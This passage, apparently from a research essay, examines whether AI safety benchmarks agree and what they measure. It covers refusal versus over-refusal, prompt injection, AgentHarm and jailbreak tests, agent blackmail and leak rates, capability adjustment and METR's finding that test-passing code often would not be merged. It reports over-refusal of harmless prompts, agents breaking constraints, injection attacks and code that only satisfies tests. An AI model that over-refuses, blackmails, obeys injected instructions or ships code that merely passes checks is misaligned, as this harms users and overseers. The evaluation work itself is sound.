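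Desai and colleagues also compared answers to single questions, on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. They modelled the chance of a right answer as 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula twice, once giving each model a single ability for both benchmarks and once giving it a separate ability for each. If the two benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities should hardly improve the predictions. Desai and colleagues scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities raised AUC by an average of 0.012 within capability concepts and 0.032 within safety concepts.

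### Refusal against over-refusal

Models that score higher on some safety benchmarks tend to score lower on others. The average correlation between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks was −0.42, with both scored so that higher is better. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones too. The correlation was −0.51 among the older models and −0.30 among the newer ones. It was −0.48 when a different language model graded four of the benchmarks.

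At the level of single questions, using separate abilities for the two benchmarks instead of a single one improved predictions by 0.062 when one benchmark measured refusal and the other over-refusal, more than for any other combination of concepts. A single trait could also produce this gain. Readiness to refuse, for example, helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other, and the single-ability version cannot represent this because it assumes that a higher ability helps on both.

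A correlation of −0.42 is also far from −1, so some models do well on both. The conflict doesn't extend to every safety score. Wang and colleagues ran XSTest, which has harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful. Across 17 models, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and answering the harmless prompts was only +0.01 after adjusting for capability. Claude-3-Haiku refused 60% of the harmless prompts and o3-mini 30%, while no other model refused more than 15%.

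### Benchmarks that may have the wrong label

A benchmark can also fit another group better than its own. Desai and colleagues tested for this with a relabelling statistic. They took the benchmark's average correlation with the group they suspected it belonged to, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with its current group. A positive result favours the new label.

| Benchmark | Current label | Suggested label | Statistic | 95% interval |
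|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ-accuracy | Bias | Reasoning | +0.15 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| DecodingTrust-Fair | Bias | Knowledge | +0.14 | 0.05 to 0.24 |

As a check, the same test was run on OR-Bench's over-refusal score. The score fitted its own label better than the labels "reasoning", "knowledge" or "comprehension", with statistics between −0.62 and −0.52.

The questions help explain the results. In one BBQ question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. DecodingTrust-Fair has models predict from personal details whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year, and penalises differences in the predictions between groups. A model that has learned more about real inequality may produce larger differences and so score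 worse.

"Knowledge" is an odd label for DecodingTrust-Fair, since its correlation with knowledge tests is negative. The evidence for this relabelling is also weaker than it looks, because Desai and colleagues formed the hypothesis after seeing the correlations in the same data, whereas the BBQ hypothesis came from earlier research. In both cases, the bias benchmarks agree so little with one another that even moderate correlations with other kinds of benchmark can make one look misclassified.

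According to Desai and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic reported only one bias benchmark, BBQ-accuracy, when they released GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If BBQ-accuracy mostly measures reasoning, those releases contained little evidence about bias.

### Shared subject or shared format?

Desai and colleagues next tested whether benchmarks agree because they measure the same concept or because they use the same score format. For every pair of benchmarks drawn from reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they recorded how closely the two rankings of models correlated, whether the concept was the same, and whether the format was the same. They then used a partial Mantel test, a kind of regression for pairwise data, to estimate how much a shared concept and a shared format each add to the correlation.

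The test used two alternative groupings of formats. The first has three classes: multiple choice, free answers that must match a fixed text, and free answers graded by an LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' answers). The second only separates the LLM-judge format from all others.

| Grouping of formats | Effect of shared concept | Effect of shared format |
|---|---|---|
| Three classes | +0.138 | +0.275 |
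| Two classes | −0.058 | +0.526 |

Both groupings are defensible, and format is the stronger predictor in both. An auditor using three classes would also report that benchmarks on the same subject agree more than others, even after allowing for format, but one using two classes would not.

The choice of benchmarks probably explains the difference. Nine of the ten refusal scores in the dataset come from an LLM judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension scores do. With two format classes, whether two benchmarks share a format is therefore almost the same as whether they both measure refusal or both measure capability. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks rank models in similar ways, so separating those two concepts explains nothing more. With three format classes, two reasoning benchmarks can differ in format and still agree, and that agreement counts towards the effect of concept.

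So the effect of 0.526 may be partly due to subject. Among the refusal scores, only a multiple-choice task from SG-Bench groups with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the other refusal benchmarks. This supports an effect of format, but the evidence comes from one benchmark.

The bias benchmarks provide stronger evidence that benchmark design affects scores. One benchmark's scores for gender and racial bias correlated more strongly than two benchmarks' scores for gender bias, by an average of 0.72. If "gender bias" and "racial bias" were coherent properties, the reverse should be true.

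### The same models in different orders

Low correlations matter to a developer because which model looks safest depends on the benchmark. The table shows six of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues tested on all three of their main benchmarks, with each model's rank among the 18 in brackets. Higher scores are safer, and the R-Judge column gives specificity.

| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge |
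|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 (1st) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.04 (18th) |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.81 (2nd) | 0.77 (11th) | 0.40 (15th) |
| o3-mini | 0.77 (4th) | 0.87 (6th) | 0.97 (1st) |
| Nova-Lite | 0.76 (5th) | 0.88 (5th) | 0.94 (2nd) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 (13th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.79 (6th) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.39 (14th) | 0.31 (18th) | 0.28 (16th) |

A developer who relied on AgentHarm would choose Llama-3.1-8B, which is last or next to last on the other two benchmarks. One who relied on InjecAgent would choose GPT-4.1-nano. Rankings also depend on the metric, since GPT-4.1-nano drops from 6th to 15th on R-Judge if models are scored by balanced accuracy instead of specificity. However, Nova-Lite and o3-mini do fairly well on all three benchmarks, and Llama-3.3-70B does badly on all three.

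Across all models with both scores, the correlation is +0.30 between R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent, +0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. These estimates come from 18 to 21 models each, and leaving out one developer's models can change them considerably.

AgentHarm agrees much better with the separate jailbreak test, which measures similar behaviour, than with avoiding blackmail and leaks. After adjustment for capability, the correlation is +0.72 on 19 models for the jailbreak test, against +0.13 for avoiding blackmail and leaks. This fits what convergent and discriminant validity require, since AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. A shared method could explain some of the agreement, because both use graders from OpenAI, but a Gemini grader reproduced the jailbreak scores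 almost exactly. Two models have no AgentHarm score, which is a bigger source of uncertainty. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would fall to +0.46 and its 95% interval would include zero.

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison using 12 newer models. They used AgentHarm, two prompt-injection benchmarks (InjecAgent and AgentDojo), and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to reach a target. The figures in this table are rates of unsafe behaviour, so lower is better.

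| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no score | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 ranks last of the 12 models on ODCV-Bench and last among those scored on AgentHarm, but first on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on ODCV-Bench and ties for last on AgentDojo.

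Li and colleagues measured agreement among all four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every ranking is the same. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.25 on average, so these agree slightly less than expected by chance. Ignoring ties, a W of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks.

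This result is less informative than it looks. Ten of the 11 models scored 0.00 on InjecAgent and the other scored 0.02, so these scores give almost no information about the models' order. The saturation rule that Desai and colleagues used would have excluded this benchmark. On AgentHarm, ten of the 11 models scored between 0.04 and 0.20. Each was tested on only 50 tasks, so the 95% intervals overlap even for the lowest and highest of these ten scores, and much of the order within the group could be noise. However, noise cannot explain the reversals on AgentDojo, where each model faced about 250 attacks.

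The two injection benchmarks are supposed to test the same weakness, yet GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every attack on one and none on the other, AgentDojo. Li and colleagues regard the AgentDojo result as a real vulnerability, because models ranked similarly across four of its simulated workplaces. But those workplaces share code and a scoring method, so a fault in either could affect all four in the same way. The scores alone are not enough to determine whether the attacks differ in kind or something went wrong in one of the tests.

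### From a score to a claim about risk

Even perfect agreement between safety benchmarks would not show that they measure real-world danger. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found several gaps between what the benchmarks test and what people might infer from them. They call their counts indicative because they coded the benchmarks by hand.

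- 81% test only known risks that the makers defined in advance.
- 79% reduce safety mainly or entirely to a pass rate.
- 68% use isolated exchanges of a single turn.
- 38% base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.
- 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

Yu and colleagues call the result a "proxy of a proxy" because a set of prompts stands in for safety, and a number computed from the outputs stands in for behaviour on those prompts. Halving a toxicity score, for instance, might not halve the harm to users.

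Yu and colleagues suggest a partial correction, multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how often such requests occur in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so its failure rate was about seven times higher for sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, 0.05% of queries concerned self-harm and 5.93% sexual content. The weighted rates are therefore about 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content. (They print a smaller figure for sexual content, but their inputs give about 900.) The calculation still ignores severity, and one harmful answer about self-harm could matter far more than many about sex.

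### Faulty tests or a concept with several parts?

The low agreement has two main possible explanations. Some of the benchmarks may be faulty, with scores that reflect format, reasoning or a grader's quirks more than safety. Or safety may consist of several properties that don't necessarily rise and fall together.

Desai and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up scores for five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. A baby can do well on one sign and badly on another, and the total is still useful because each sign matters for the baby's health. Low correlations are a problem when questions are all supposed to measure one trait, but not when the items form a checklist. Yu and colleagues likewise say that safety is not a unitary concept.

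For comparisons between different behaviours, the checklist reading is more convincing. Nobody has a strong reason to expect a model that resists planted instructions to also refuse a user's harmful request. If many models differ mainly in how cautious they are, one would expect the inverse relation between refusal and over-refusal. But a developer who accepts this reading can no longer use one benchmark as a stand-in for safety as a whole. Combining scores for the separate behaviours also requires deciding how much each one matters, which cannot be determined from correlations.

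The checklist reading is less convincing when benchmarks with the same narrow label disagree. Some of the benchmarks may be faulty, as the BBQ and SG-Bench cases suggest, or their makers may disagree about the concept itself. Some bias benchmarks penalise any difference in how a model treats groups, while one in the sample rewards models that treat groups differently where the context calls for it. A model could do badly on one of these because it does well on the other, even if neither benchmark is faulty.

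To tell these explanations apart, an auditor could give the same models the same harmful requests as multiple-choice questions, free-text prompts and agent tasks. If the models' ranking depends mostly on the format, the benchmarks disagree mainly because of how they test. If the ranking for each behaviour stays the same across formats but differs between behaviours, safety has several parts. Harmless versions of the agent tasks would also show which models fail because they lack the ability.

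The most direct evidence would come from behaviour outside the benchmark. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, compare safety tests with personality questionnaires, where answers that indicate extraversion are informative only if the people who give them behave in an extraverted way. They argue that a language model's answers about a short hypothetical scenario may not predict what an agent built on the same model does, because the agent receives far more information and can take many more actions. They accept that whether the answers predict the agent's behaviour is still an open empirical question.

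Every benchmark in this dispute can be judged by whether it predicts the safety outcome it is meant to measure. A good injection benchmark should predict which agents are vulnerable to new attacks in realistic use, and a good refusal benchmark should predict which models help real users do harm. If two benchmarks disagree but each predicts its own outcome, both are sound and measure different parts of safety. Developers have little reason to use a benchmark that predicts no such outcome, even if it agrees with the others.

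## Does the answer change with the way capability is measured?

A safety benchmark may predict a real outcome only because more capable models do better on both. In that case, it would add little to an ordinary capability test. Auditors therefore ask whether a safety benchmark measures anything besides capability. To answer, they must choose among several measures of capability.

### The Safetywashing method

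Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examine this question across dozens of models and benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. If a "safety" score rises whenever a developer trains a larger model, the developer can advertise any larger model as a safer one. Their test has three steps.

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark, and rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, the mathematics test GSM8K and the common-sense test HellaSwag.
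2. Find the first principal component of the table. A model's capability score is C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂, where each z is its rescaled score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight in the component.
3. Turn every safety score so that higher means safer, and compute its Spearman correlation with C across the models.

The first component explained 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Ren and colleagues also correlated each safety score with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

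| Safety benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress on supervising AI, using long texts | +0.89 | +0.92 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 | +0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | +0.79 | +0.80 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | +0.29 | +0.03 |
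| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

For comparison, the 12 capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. By that standard, several safety benchmarks looked like more capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability and compute. All the language models were open-weight and dated from mid-2024 or earlier, so these results are evidence about that generation.

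"Around half" also depends on how an auditor treats negative correlations. The paper's main text gives 24 correlations for chat models, including two that compare calibration metrics with accuracy on MMLU. Twelve are above +0.4, Ren and colleagues' cutoff for a low correlation, and six are below −0.4. If the worry is that developers will pass off larger models as safer ones, only the first 12 matter, because larger models do worse on the other six. But if the question is whether a benchmark measures anything besides capability, all 18 are suspect. WMDP's biology score ranks models almost exactly in reverse order of capability, so it adds about as little information beyond capability as QuALITY does.

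How closely calibration tracks accuracy depends on the metric used to score calibration. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence. Across chat models, the Brier score correlates at 0.955 with accuracy on MMLU, while root-mean-square calibration error, another measure of calibration, correlates at only 0.20. Ren and colleagues explain this by splitting the Brier score, in its simplest form, into the squared calibration error and a remainder that averages a(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better). An auditor who used the Brier score to compare chat models' calibration would mostly be comparing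 their accuracy.

Desai and colleagues suspected that BBQ, a bias benchmark, measures reasoning. BBQ's correlation with capability is −0.37 in the half of the benchmark where the context leaves the answer open and +0.77 in the half where the context settles it.

### What each measure of capability leaves out

Researchers disagree about which benchmarks measure capability. Ren and colleagues tested GPQA as a safety benchmark because researchers use it to study how people might supervise AI that knows more than they do. GPQA's correlation with capability was 0.78. Two years later, Wang and colleagues used GPQA as half of their capability measure.

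| Measure of capability | How an auditor gets it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| First component | Weighted sum of scores on several benchmarks | Skills that those benchmarks do not test |
| MMLU/GPQA composite | Average of the two rescaled scores | Tool use and planning |
| Training compute | About 6 × parameters × training tokens | Better data, better algorithms and later fine-tuning |
| Agent task success | Share of tasks an agent completes, as in τ²-bench | Anything those tasks do not require |
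| Epoch Capabilities Index | One scale fitted to 39 benchmarks | A model's particular strengths and weaknesses |

The 12 benchmarks behind the first component in *Safetywashing* test knowledge, language and reasoning, but none tests models as agents. The component can also rank the same model families differently before and after fine-tuning. Qwen-1.5 72B scores far above Llama-3 8B among base models (2.14 against 0.43) but below it among chat models (0.76 against 1.10). Fine-tuning may have changed what these models can do, or only how well they answer in the format the benchmarks require.

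Using training compute instead of the first component as the capability score would not have changed the main conclusion. Of the 12 safety scores whose correlation with capability is above +0.4, nine also have a published correlation with compute, and all nine are above +0.4 on that measure. This is weaker support than it seems, because compute and the capability score rank the models in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.965 among base models). Compute figures are also hard to get. Ren and colleagues had figures or estimates for 21 of their 26 chat models, and according to the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones.

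Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built its index to compare models over longer periods than any single benchmark allows, because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. A single scale makes sense only if benchmarks mostly agree. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for those in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

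Some of that agreement comes from the choice of models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks that cover a long period. An auditor who compares only this year's models should therefore expect less agreement. The index correlates strongly with nearly all the benchmarks partly because they are its inputs, so testing GPQA against an index that includes GPQA would give too high a correlation.

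A single scale also hides some differences. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one dimension approximates the scores well, but a second remains, named after Anthropic's Claude models. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four skills, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models.

Adjusting an audit of agent safety for task success could remove some of the behaviour that the safety benchmark is supposed to detect. An agent that stops to ask permission or refuses a doubtful step may fail the task because it is cautious. Wang and colleagues also tried a function-calling test in a pilot, but its scores rewarded strict syntax.

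### Comparing models of equal capability

Once an auditor has chosen a measure of capability, partial correlation shows whether two scores are still associated after adjusting for it. In this invented example, five models are ranked from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) on three scores.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Task success | Safety residual | Task residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
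| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | +0.2 | −0.8 |

Safety and task success have a correlation of 0.8, but each also has a correlation of 0.9 with capability. To adjust for capability, the auditor fits a straight line that predicts a model's rank on each of the other two scores from its capability rank. Here the line is the same for both: 3 + 0.9 × (capability rank − 3). Model A has a capability rank of 1, so its predicted safety rank is 1.2. Its actual safety rank is 2, which leaves a residual of +0.8. The correlation between the safety residuals and the task success residuals is called the partial correlation. It is −0.05, so among models of equal capability, the safety score barely predicts task success.

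The auditor can get the same result without calculating residuals. If r is the correlation between safety and task success, and a and b are their correlations with capability, the partial correlation is (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). Here the partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.81) / 0.19, or −0.05.

Wang and colleagues also rank the residuals before correlating them. In the five-model example, this second ranking changes the correlation from −0.05 to −0.5, which shows how fragile such figures are with so few models. On 18 real models the effect is smaller but not always negligible. Without the second ranking, R-Judge has a higher adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks than InjecAgent does (+0.49 against +0.41). With it, InjecAgent has the higher correlation (+0.47 against +0.41). The correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance barely changes, from +0.74 to +0.75.

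### Capability and three outside outcomes

The capability composite in the audit by Wang and colleagues is the average of rescaled MMLU and GPQA scores. The table shows how the composite correlates with three outcomes from outside the audited benchmarks, and how each safety score correlates with those outcomes after adjusting for the composite. A higher value is better or safer on every measure, and each correlation is based on 19 to 21 models.

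| Outcome | Capability composite | R-Judge specificity, adjusted | InjecAgent, adjusted | AgentHarm, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | +0.60 | −0.09 | +0.16 | −0.23 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.13 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 | −0.11 | +0.21 | +0.72 |

More capable models complete more tasks, but they tend to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks, and they resist jailbreaks about as well as less capable models. Whether "safety" follows capability therefore depends on which safety outcome the auditor measures. The contrast between task success and misalignment is fairly firm. On the 20 models with both scores, the two scores' correlations with capability differ by 1.00 (95% interval 0.49 to 1.48), and leaving out any one developer's models makes little difference. The negative correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and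 leaks is less certain on its own. Its interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09, and the correlation shrinks to −0.16 on an expanded panel of 40 models.

In the first row, the composite and task success correlate at +0.60, slightly less than the capability benchmarks in *Safetywashing* correlated with one another on average. An auditor who adjusted for task success instead of the composite would compare noticeably different groups of "equally capable" models.

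After adjustment, no safety score has a detectable association with task success, but the estimates are very imprecise. For AgentHarm, the interval runs from −0.79 to +0.23.

Only one adjusted correlation is clearly different from zero, the +0.72 between AgentHarm and resisting jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the residuals at random, a correlation this strong appeared about once in 2,000 shuffles. But models from the same developer often resemble each other, so the 19 models provide less evidence than 19 independent models would. To account for this, they repeatedly resampled whole developers with replacement and recalculated the correlation each time. The resulting 95% interval is wide, from +0.17 to +0.97.

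Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result supports AgentHarm as a measure of that behaviour but not of safety in general. Replacing the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate still gives +0.67, so the result does not seem to be explained by failed attempts, which AgentHarm counts as safe. The result covers only models that could run AgentHarm's tools.

Adjusting for the composite probably changes this result little, because the composite is almost unrelated to jailbreak resistance. Another measure of capability might be more closely related to it, such as skill with tools, which AgentHarm's tasks require.

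### Should an auditor adjust for capability at all?

The argument for adjusting rests on four premises.

1. A developer who reports a safety score offers it as evidence of something that a capability score does not already show.
2. Capability affects scores on many safety benchmarks.
3. The auditor's measure captures the kind of capability that affects them.
4. The part of a safety score that capability predicts is not part of the safety property itself.

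If all four premises hold, an auditor should remove the influence of capability before interpreting a safety score. *Safetywashing* provides good evidence that safety scores often correlate with capability, although correlation alone does not prove that capability causes the scores to change. The last two premises are more doubtful.

Controlling for a poor measure of capability removes only part of capability's influence. Suppose that safety and task success each have a correlation of 0.9 with true capability and have nothing else in common, so their correlation with each other is 0.81. The auditor's measure has a correlation of only 0.8 with true capability, and its errors are random, so its correlation with each of the two scores is 0.72. The partial correlation between safety and task success is then (0.81 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.6, although with a perfect measure it would be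 0. The auditor would report a substantial link after controlling for capability, even though capability explains all of it.

Errors in measuring capability can also hide a real link. If capability raises a safety score but also makes blackmail more likely, any influence left after adjustment lowers the correlation between the score and avoiding blackmail, and may cancel a real positive association. Wang and colleagues warn that errors in their MMLU and GPQA scores could shrink the adjusted correlations. They describe every adjusted result as conditional on the composite of those scores, which does not measure tool use or planning. An auditor can repeat the adjustment with a different capability measure, but agreement between two measures is reassuring only if they miss different abilities. MMLU and GPQA would be a weak check on each other because both consist of exam questions.

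Adjusting for capability can also remove part of the safety being measured. To recognise that an agent is about to delete the wrong database, a model has to understand what the agent is doing. If more capable models catch more of these errors, they are better monitors, and a developer has no reason to discount the improvement.

I think this objection succeeds against adjusting in every case, but it leaves the argument in *Safetywashing* mostly intact.

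Ren and colleagues asked where safety researchers should focus their effort, and a problem that shrinks as models improve needs less of it, even if the problem is serious. A developer choosing a monitor today has a different question and should look at the unadjusted score. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. A benchmark that scored models by flipping coins would have a correlation of about zero.

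### Separating abilities question by question

All of these methods give each benchmark one score, although its questions may test different things. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from a non-profit AI research institute, works with single questions instead. It uses item response theory, the approach behind the formula that Desai and colleagues fitted to pairs of benchmarks, but allows each model several abilities at once. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of such models. With two abilities, the chance of a right answer is

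P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ measure how much the question depends on each, and d measures how easy the question is. Suppose one model has a reasoning ability of +1 and a safety ability of −1, while another has the reverse. On a question with a₁ = 2, a₂ = 0 and d = 0, the first model has an 88% chance of success and the second has a 12% chance. If the question instead depends equally on both abilities, each model has a 50% chance, so both have the same expected score on a test made up of such questions.

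Ai2 fitted its model to the answers of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. The fit produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. The table shows how scores on some of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension. Because the direction of a fitted dimension is arbitrary, the safety column reverses Ai2's signs so that a positive number means safer models score higher.

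| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | +0.97 | +0.21 |
| WildJailbreak | +0.14 | +0.90 |
| HarmBench | +0.32 | +0.90 |
| XSTest | +0.46 | +0.53 |
| BBQ | +0.85 | +0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | −0.21 |

The results for BBQ and WMDP, which come from a different method and many more models, support the earlier findings. WMDP's −0.89 is close to the −0.81 to −0.88 that *Safetywashing* reports for the benchmark's three subjects. By contrast, reasoning ability does not explain what most jailbreak benchmarks measure.

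The analysis also finds that questions within a single benchmark can measure different things. Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 questions, 250 are harmless requests that test for over-refusal. The harmful requests depend mainly on safety, and the harmless ones depend more on reasoning. In HarmBench, requests for content such as phishing emails depend on safety, but requests for copyrighted song lyrics depend on it much less. An auditor who correlated only the total scores with capability would miss these differences.

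Ai2 tested the fitted abilities by using them to predict answers left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 79% of the time, against 70% for a simpler method that assumes a model does as well on every question as on the benchmark overall. A plain average was slightly better, though, for ranking models on unseen questions.

The two dimensions depend on what went into the analysis. Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite that focuses heavily on jailbreaks and harmful requests, so "safety" here mostly means handling such requests well. A collection with more agent tasks might produce other dimensions. The models all date from March 2025 or earlier. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution more generally, in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, that data from AI benchmarks often differ from the human test data that standard methods of this kind were designed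 for. A school exam may have thousands of candidates and 50 questions, whereas Ai2 had 100 models and 34,000 questions.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Even a narrow capability such as fixing software can look very different under two reasonable measures. In SWE-bench Verified, a model writes code changes to fix 500 real problems from open-source projects, and each change passes if it satisfies a set of automatic tests. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the change and decides whether to merge it (accept it into the project).

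METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written changes to 95 problems, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval gets 50%.

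After correcting for inconsistency among the maintainers, approval rates were still 24 points below test pass rates on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the correction, the gap was 35 points. Even with the correction, roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some of these had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or did not fix the problem.

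METR also converted both results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
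| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The models' ranking changes as well as their scores. GPT-5 ranks second when judged by tests but joint last when judged by maintainers, who found its code quality much weaker than that of the Claude models. The times are rough estimates, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate.

Models score higher when judged by tests than by maintainers in all three projects, with gaps of 18, 23 and 43 points. They still do if a change counts as a success whenever a maintainer considers it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. It is much less certain that models are improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard. The estimated difference is 9.6 points a year, but it falls to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, if METR includes only models that were the best available at release. In one project, the difference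 reverses.

An earlier, smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found an even larger gap between test results and human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks, but METR's own staff judged none of the 15 changes they reviewed ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average. Part of the difference from the later result comes from the stricter standard used in 2025. A change then failed if it lacked adequate tests of its own, as all four did, whereas in 2026 METR told maintainers to ignore that requirement. The 2025 tasks were also larger.

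Both standards can be too strict, so neither is simply the correct one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that automatic tests can reject valid solutions because developers write them to check one particular change. Maintainers' reviews can understate a model's ability, since a model in these comparisons had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets feedback and tries again. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2025, so the size of the gap may be different for current models.

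For a safety audit, the change in GPT-5's position matters more than the size of the gap. Suppose that safety scores tend to rise with coding ability and that GPT-5's safety score is in the middle of the five. An auditor who measured ability by tests would consider GPT-5 strong and find it less safe than expected, while one who relied on maintainers would consider it weak and find it safer than expected.

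## How far can the evaluation code and the grader move a result?

METR's maintainers and the automatic tests applied different standards to the same code changes. Even when everyone agrees on the standard, the software that puts questions to the model and marks its answers can change a result. Berriche and colleagues measured this on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. They ran ten models, four of them specialised for cybersecurity. They found 15 recurring failure modes, meaning features of the evaluation procedure that can change a score without any change in the model's ability, and every benchmark had at least two.

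Evaluators often have to guess a benchmark's settings, so two careful teams could run the same benchmark differently. For each benchmark, Berriche and colleagues compared the documentation with the released code on nine settings, such as the prompt's wording, the output limit and the treatment of unreadable answers. Of the 72 settings, the documentation left 36 undefined and did not match the code on another eight.

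### Re-scoring old answers and generating new ones

An auditor can measure the effect of a setting by re-scoring or re-generation. Re-scoring keeps the model's stored answers and changes only a later step, such as the rule for finding the answer in the text, so any difference in the score must come from that step. Re-generation changes an earlier step, such as the prompt or the output limit, so the model has to answer the questions again. The difference can then also include ordinary variation between runs, which Berriche and colleagues did not measure.

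Measuring one of the largest effects required generating new model outputs. RedSage-Bench's official settings end a model's output at the first line break, which suits a model that replies with a single letter. Qwen3.6 writes out some reasoning first, with a line break before any answer, so its output was cut off before there was an answer to mark, and it scored 0.0%. Berriche and colleagues let the model write until it finished, with enough room to complete its reasoning, and removed the reasoning before looking for the answer. The score rose to 85.9%. Qwen3.6 was the only model in the audit penalised by this seemingly neutral setting.

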